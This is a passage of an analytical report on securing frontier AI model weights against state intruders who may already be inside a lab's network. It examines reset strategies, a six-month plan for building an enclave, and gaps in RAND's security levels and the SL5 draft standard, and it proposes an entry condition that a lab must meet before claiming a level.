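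Resets become much more useful when the lab also limits outgoing data. Suppose the limit is low enough that copying the weights takes a year. Without resets, one break-in could be enough to copy them all. If the lab resets at least every 30 days, a thief can keep the part they have already copied but would need at least 13 break-ins to get everything. If the lab has a 20% chance of noticing each break-in, the thief finishes undetected only about 5% of the time.

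The game also assumes that every reset works, but the record of real evictions doesn't support this. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest a more realistic version in which reinstalling a machine's software costs more than patching it but removes an attacker who used an unknown flaw, which patching doesn't. Altered firmware could survive both, and neither removes a recruited employee. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) extends the game to include insiders.

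*FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) extends the game to several targets at once. In one version the attacker wins by taking any single target, and in another they have to take all of them. A lab with ten copies of its weights is in the first version, which is easier for the attacker, since stealing any one copy is enough. The lab can move towards the second by deleting copies and requiring two people to approve access.

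### An order of work for the lab with six months

The lab should begin by protecting the weights it already has. In the first few weeks, it can delete spare copies and limit outgoing data, and both will look like ordinary upgrades. It should also order the enclave equipment that takes longest to arrive, such as servers and network hardware, and ask its chip suppliers for the security features it will want in later generations of chips.

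A lab should keep quiet about the enclave at first, because an intruder who learns that the next model will be out of reach may take more risks to steal the current one. It should therefore search discreetly for intruders, and evict any it finds, before making any company-wide announcement.

The lab should copy code and data into the enclave only after that work. In the meantime, a small team can set up the new machines, accounts and administrators' computers, none of which depend on files from the old network. The team can also rehearse a complete rebuild of the enclave while it is still empty and mistakes do no harm.

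If the enclave has enough chips at the end of the six months, the lab can train the model there. If it doesn't, the lab can train on the hardened network and move the finished weights into the enclave, or delay the run. It should decide in advance what would justify a delay, because the pressure to start will be greatest when the chips are ready but the security isn't. Amodei's condition, that Anthropic must be satisfied with its progress by January, is a reasonable start, but writing down specific tests would make it harder for a lab to convince itself that it is ready when it isn't. For example, a lab could require that hired attackers with an ordinary employee's account fail to reach the storage where the weights will go.

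The lab also needs a rule for when both projects need the same engineers. Until the enclave holds valuable weights, the old network should come first, because a thief would look there. Once the new model is in the enclave, the enclave should come first, but the old network will still need enough staff to protect the models still on it and the code the enclave will import next.

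## Do staged security roadmaps assume the lab starts uncompromised?

A staged roadmap raises a lab's security one level at a time, usually on RAND's scale, as its models become more capable. Suppose a lab has installed everything that RAND lists for SL4, but an intruder who got in three years ago still has a foothold. The lab has followed the roadmap, but a state may still be able to steal its weights. Whether the lab is at SL4 depends on what a level means, which the published documents mostly leave open.

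RAND doesn't say that a lab must be free of intruders before starting the roadmap, or that the lab can assume it is. From SL3 upwards, RAND requires regular searches for intruders, but no level depends on the results.

### What the documents require

Three later documents build on the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends it to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, again with five levels. Thiergart and colleagues are turning SL5 into a detailed standard, and Nevo proposed a government programme to make SL5 possible. The table compares these three documents and the original scale on the points that matter most to a lab that may already have an intruder.

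| Question | RAND | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Thiergart and colleagues | Nevo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it state a starting condition? | Not for the lab; outside attackers at levels 1 to 3 start without access | Uses the same attacker definitions | Not in the threat model, which gives the attacker "access developed over decades" | Not covered |
| Must the lab search for intruders first? | Regular searches from SL3, with no required result | Periodic inspections of sensitive devices from level 3 | Tests a sample of AI chips on delivery; no search in the access, facility or staff controls | Not covered, but proposes quarterly attack exercises |
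| Must the tools and machines be clean? | Comparison with a reference copy from SL3 | Reproducible builds and hardware checks at level 4 | Only tested and signed code in Weight Enclaves | Proposes audits of labs' existing software |
| Must the lab replace old credentials? | Routine password changes from SL2 | Short-lived administrator access from level 3 | Its identification control covers AI chips, not staff accounts | Not covered |
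| Must existing staff pass new vetting? | Every six months from SL3, for staff with sensitive access | Screens new hires at level 3; government clearance or an equivalent at level 5 | Before access, then every 13 to 18 months | Proposes better screening, without separating new and existing staff |

"Not covered" doesn't mean that a roadmap assumes the lab starts uncompromised. Nevo's proposal lists jobs for government agencies, so password resets would fall outside its scope. Thiergart and colleagues limited version 0.1 to measures that take years to prepare, and a lab can search for intruders or issue new passwords much faster. Their full standard will build on existing government requirements. The NIST catalogue they work from already has a control for threat hunting (searching for intruders who have got past the other defences), which they could adapt.

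The answer is clearest for staff. Under the SL5 draft, long-serving employees need screening before entering the new environment, just as new hires do. The draft allows provisional access during the checks if the lab adds other safeguards. RAND's six-month interval at SL3 is, oddly, shorter than the 13 months that the SL5 draft sets for the people who look after the weights, although the draft also requires intensive monitoring of those people.

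RAND comes closest to requiring a search for existing intrusions. At SL3 it asks for frequent compromise assessments, in which specialists look through a network for signs that someone has broken in. At SL4 these assessments must run continuously and cover every device with access, including employees' computers. RAND doesn't say that a lab must complete an assessment before claiming a level, or what should happen to the claim if the specialists find signs of a break-in.

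It does set one condition of this kind at SL2, where an accredited outside company has to review the system and try to break in before anyone considers it secure. But penetration testers look for ways in, and if an intruder used a stolen password two years ago and has since created a normal-looking account, they may have no weakness to find.

Some other controls work much better if the lab is clean when it installs them. At SL3, RAND recommends that the lab keep a "gold image", a read-only reference copy of the software that protects the weights, and compare the copies in use with it. If the lab makes the reference copy from a compromised machine, both copies contain the implant and the comparison won't detect it. RAND doesn't say where the reference copy should come from.

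Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend software that learns how each user normally behaves and reports anything unusual. If an intruder is already using an administrator's account while the software is learning, the software will treat some of the intruder's habits as normal. Neither requirement specifies that the lab must start uncompromised, but both give much less protection if an intruder is already inside.

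### What access the attacker starts with

RAND describes the attacker at each level by the number of people, the time, the money and what they already have. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions:

| Level | Size of the operation | Existing access to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | None |
| 2 | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | None |
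| 3 | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | None for outsiders; insiders have their own |
| 4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Not mentioned |
| 5 | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | "access developed over decades" |

The lower levels do state a starting condition, but for the attacker rather than the lab. A lab that truthfully claims SL3 could probably stop a disloyal employee or a criminal group that starts from outside. The claim doesn't cover a state group that got in last year.

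The level 4 definition no longer rules out existing access, but it doesn't include it either. The level 5 wording could mean access to the lab itself, but it probably refers mainly to things like phone networks and suppliers, since OpenAI and Anthropic haven't existed for decades.

RAND's security measures rest on less optimistic assumptions than these definitions. RAND tells labs at SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, perhaps because they are insiders or know about unreported flaws. It also calls for independent layers of defence, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. This approach is close to NIST's advice to plan for an attacker who is already present, and it would limit the damage from an intruder the lab never finds.

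The main weakness of staged roadmaps is the move from one level to the next. Each of RAND's levels includes all the controls from the levels below, so a roadmap starts as a plan for hardening an existing network. By SL4, the weights have to be in a physically separate setup, and at SL5 most work on them moves to a completely isolated network. The lab is now building an enclave, and it has to bring in software and data from systems that states could probably have broken into.

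For SL5's isolated network, RAND requires several people to approve every transfer out and limits the total to 50 gigabytes a month. Under its supplier rule, the lab must build any software going in internally or get it from an extremely reliable source. A lab with a compromised build system could fully comply with this rule and still install the intruder's code. RAND also requires a record of how each program was built, but warns that such records don't show whether someone tampered with the source code.

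Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave a similar gap. They say a lab might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its algorithmic insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. That makes sense if theft is the only concern, but much of a lab's know-how is in its training code, which also runs next to the weights. An intruder who can change code protected at level 2 may be able to get it into a system protected at level 4, which the clean source principle is meant to prevent. They focus on keeping insights secret and mostly leave tampering aside. At level 5, however, they do require checks on files that move between separate parts of the lab's environment, a rule that an enclave needs from the start.

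### Does the lab's own code count as external data?

The SL5 draft requires a lab to hold all "external data" in a separate staging area until it has passed screening. Thiergart and colleagues don't define "external". It could mean data from outside the company or data from outside the SL5 Network. Data from the lab's own older network would need screening only under the second definition.

Some of the draft's wording supports reading "external" as outside the company. The draft compares external data with hardware because both can carry attacks from "upstream sources", which sounds like suppliers. It also reproduces NIST's text on software developers, where "external" developers work for other companies and "internal" ones work in-house. On this reading, a lab could copy years of its own code and private training data into the SL5 Network without passing any of it through the staging area.

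The case for the wider meaning is stronger. Thiergart and colleagues say that the SL5 Network is air-gapped from "external networks". These must include the lab's ordinary office network, or the lab could connect it to the SL5 Network and still claim to have an air gap. Another control in the draft requires screening whenever information moves between "different security domains", meaning groups of systems under different security rules. The office network and the SL5 Network are clearly different domains. A lab following the draft should therefore screen its own files when moving them between the two, but a lab in a hurry could find wording in the draft to justify skipping this step.

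Even under the wider meaning, the screening could miss an ordinary backdoor in a training script. It is mainly for material designed to attack AI models, such as poisoned training data, or to disrupt the data centre, and the backdoor may not look like either. If the automated tools don't flag it, no person will review it at this stage.

The draft's list of what the tools should examine doesn't include checkpoints of earlier models, perhaps because a checkpoint is a model rather than something a model reads. So a backdoor in an old checkpoint could get past the screening.

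The signing rule for Weight Enclaves partly addresses this risk because it applies to all code, whatever its source. An implant could still run on the outer part of the SL5 Network, where the rules are looser. It would have no internet connection, but it could interfere with research or try to alter code that the lab later signs.

Thiergart and colleagues could settle the main question in one sentence by defining external data as anything from outside the SL5 Network, including the lab's other systems. They could also add checkpoints to the list with a few more words.

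### Two readings of a security level

RAND defines each security level by the attacks a system can likely stop. An SL4 system, for example, "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions". On this reading, the lab with the three-year-old foothold isn't at SL4, whatever it has installed, because a state can use that foothold to take the weights. The roadmap then needs no separate rule about intruders, because the definition already excludes a lab with one near its weights.

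The argument is good, but "likely" and "most" weaken it. Suppose a system stops 90% of standard state operations, and states try ten independent ones. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%, even though the system stops most operations. A system can therefore reach SL4 and still be compromised.

The other possibility is to judge a level by the controls a lab has installed, which is how people tend to use a list of requirements. RAND gives a list for each level and calls it an estimate of the minimum. On this reading, the lab reaches SL4 once it has installed everything on the SL4 list, even if an intruder is still in its network. The list includes compromise assessments, but an assessment that misses the intruder still meets the requirement.

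How the documents handle assessment supports reading RAND's scale as a set of outcomes and the SL5 draft as a set of controls. RAND says its lists are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and that a lab may reach the same goals by different means. It also calls judging whether real systems conform "challenging and even controversial".

The tests RAND recommends mostly measure results. At SL3, hired attackers get an employee's credentials and access to the code. They test each layer of defence separately, and if one layer fails, RAND counts it as a failure of the whole system. At SL4, the lab plants software that tries to copy itself and contact the internet from inside the protected setup. A team also starts from the machine that stores the weights and looks for ways to get data out. These tests are especially useful for a lab that may already be compromised, because they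 begin with the attacker inside. They can show that an intruder would have trouble getting the weights out, even if nobody knows whether one is present.

The SL5 draft is designed as a set of controls. Thiergart and colleagues let the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager approve its secure facilities. They adapted this from the rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, which a government official approves. An officer who works for the lab can check whether the doors and shielding meet the specification, but may find it harder to delay an important model because a search wasn't thorough enough.

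Company policies determine which security level a model needs. RAND noted in 2024 that these policies often defined security by the attackers a lab should be able to stop, but didn't yet include concrete plans for stopping them. Nevo criticised Google DeepMind's policy for promising only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI's for committing to no specific security measures even for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. Nevo was describing versions from 2025, so the criticism may not apply to current policies.

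Anthropic's 2025 account of its AI Safety Level 3 protections excluded targeted state attacks, so meeting that standard did not imply that the company had no state intruder. When a policy promises one of RAND's levels without saying how the company will judge it, the promise may or may not cover intruders already in the network. An outsider who hears that a lab has reached SL4 would need to know who searched for intruders, and where, before being much reassured.

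### What an entry condition could say

A roadmap could settle this with an entry condition, meaning something a lab has to do about possible intruders before it claims a new level. Most of the parts already exist somewhere in the four documents:

| What the lab would have to do | Closest existing requirement | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Have outside investigators search every system that holds or controls the weights, and list what they couldn't examine | Compromise assessments at SL3 and SL4 | A finished search before the claim |
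| Evict any intruder they find, then search again | Incident response at SL2 | The repeat search |
| Issue new credentials from machines that were never on the old network | Short-lived administrator access for insights | A complete reset, including the keys that programs use |
| Screen everything it brings in from its own older systems | Screening of external data in the SL5 draft | An explicit rule for the lab's own files |
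| Vet existing staff before they get access | Staff screening in the SL5 draft | No provisional access |

A lab should have to meet the condition before it claims the level, but it should be free to install the level's controls sooner. Otherwise a lab that couldn't finish its search would have to leave its weights less protected, which would help any intruder. RAND already advises labs in a hurry to start on slow measures from higher levels while they finish the lower ones, and an entry condition shouldn't prevent that.

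It would also be easier to meet for an enclave than for a hardened network, because the lab can at least count what it moves in.

#### What it would cost

Much of the work depends on how much code the lab has to check. Nevo says that leading AI companies can have billions of lines. If a careful reviewer gets through 200 lines an hour, a guess for illustration, a billion lines would take about 2,500 years of full-time work. A million lines of training code would take two and a half years, or about three months for a team of ten. The lab with six months before its training run could manage that if it is strict about what it copies. Checking a whole company's software by hand would take far too long, which is why Nevo wants the government to give labs better automated tools for checking code.

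The searches should add less cost than they seem to, because a lab at SL3 already has to pay for them. At that level, RAND asks for a security team of at least 5% of the company's staff, or about 150 people at a lab of 3,000. Most of the extra expense comes from bringing in outsiders and meeting a deadline.

If the search finds an intruder, the work would take much longer. CISA's eviction procedure takes a little over two months in all, and the SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 in about three times that long. A lab should therefore do the first search well before it needs SL5.

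If finding an intruder delays a valuable model, the lab that searches hardest is the most likely to be late, and its managers have a reason to hire investigators who won't find much. Using outside investigators helps, but only if the lab can't choose the most lenient firm. The condition should also take into account how well the lab searched and responded, so that a lab can find an intruder, deal with it and still reach the level.

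#### The objection that no lab could prove it

The strictest entry condition would require the lab to be uncompromised, and no lab could prove that. RAND says most advanced attackers stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Labs would probably ignore a condition that nobody can meet, or make claims they can't support.

This is a good reason not to write the condition that way, but a weaker objection to having one, because the roadmaps already include requirements that a lab can't prove it has met. Vetting can't prove that an employee is loyal, and RAND describes SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop the strongest attackers. A lab can still show how thoroughly it searched for signs of compromise.

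A lab can measure how well its investigators find intruders by having a separate team hide harmless footholds in the network before the search. If the investigators find 18 of 20, and real intruders are equally easy to find, the search has a 90% chance of catching one. A lab that had put the chance of an intruder at 30% could then lower it to about 4% if the search found none. But a state's implants are probably better hidden than the test ones. If the investigators were only half as likely to find those, the estimate would fall only to about 19%.

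The lab can add the tests that RAND recommends at SL4, starting from an ordinary account on the old network as well as from inside the protected setup. These tests don't require finding the real intruder, but the testers need at least as much access as the intruder has. An intruder with altered firmware or a recruited administrator could have more access than the testers.

A lab that did all this could report that outside investigators had searched a named set of systems by a certain date and found 18 of 20 planted footholds and no real ones, and that testers who started inside the network had failed to get the weights out. The lab still couldn't say that its network was clean, but a regulator or customer could check each part of the report, which they can't do when a lab says only that it has reached SL4.
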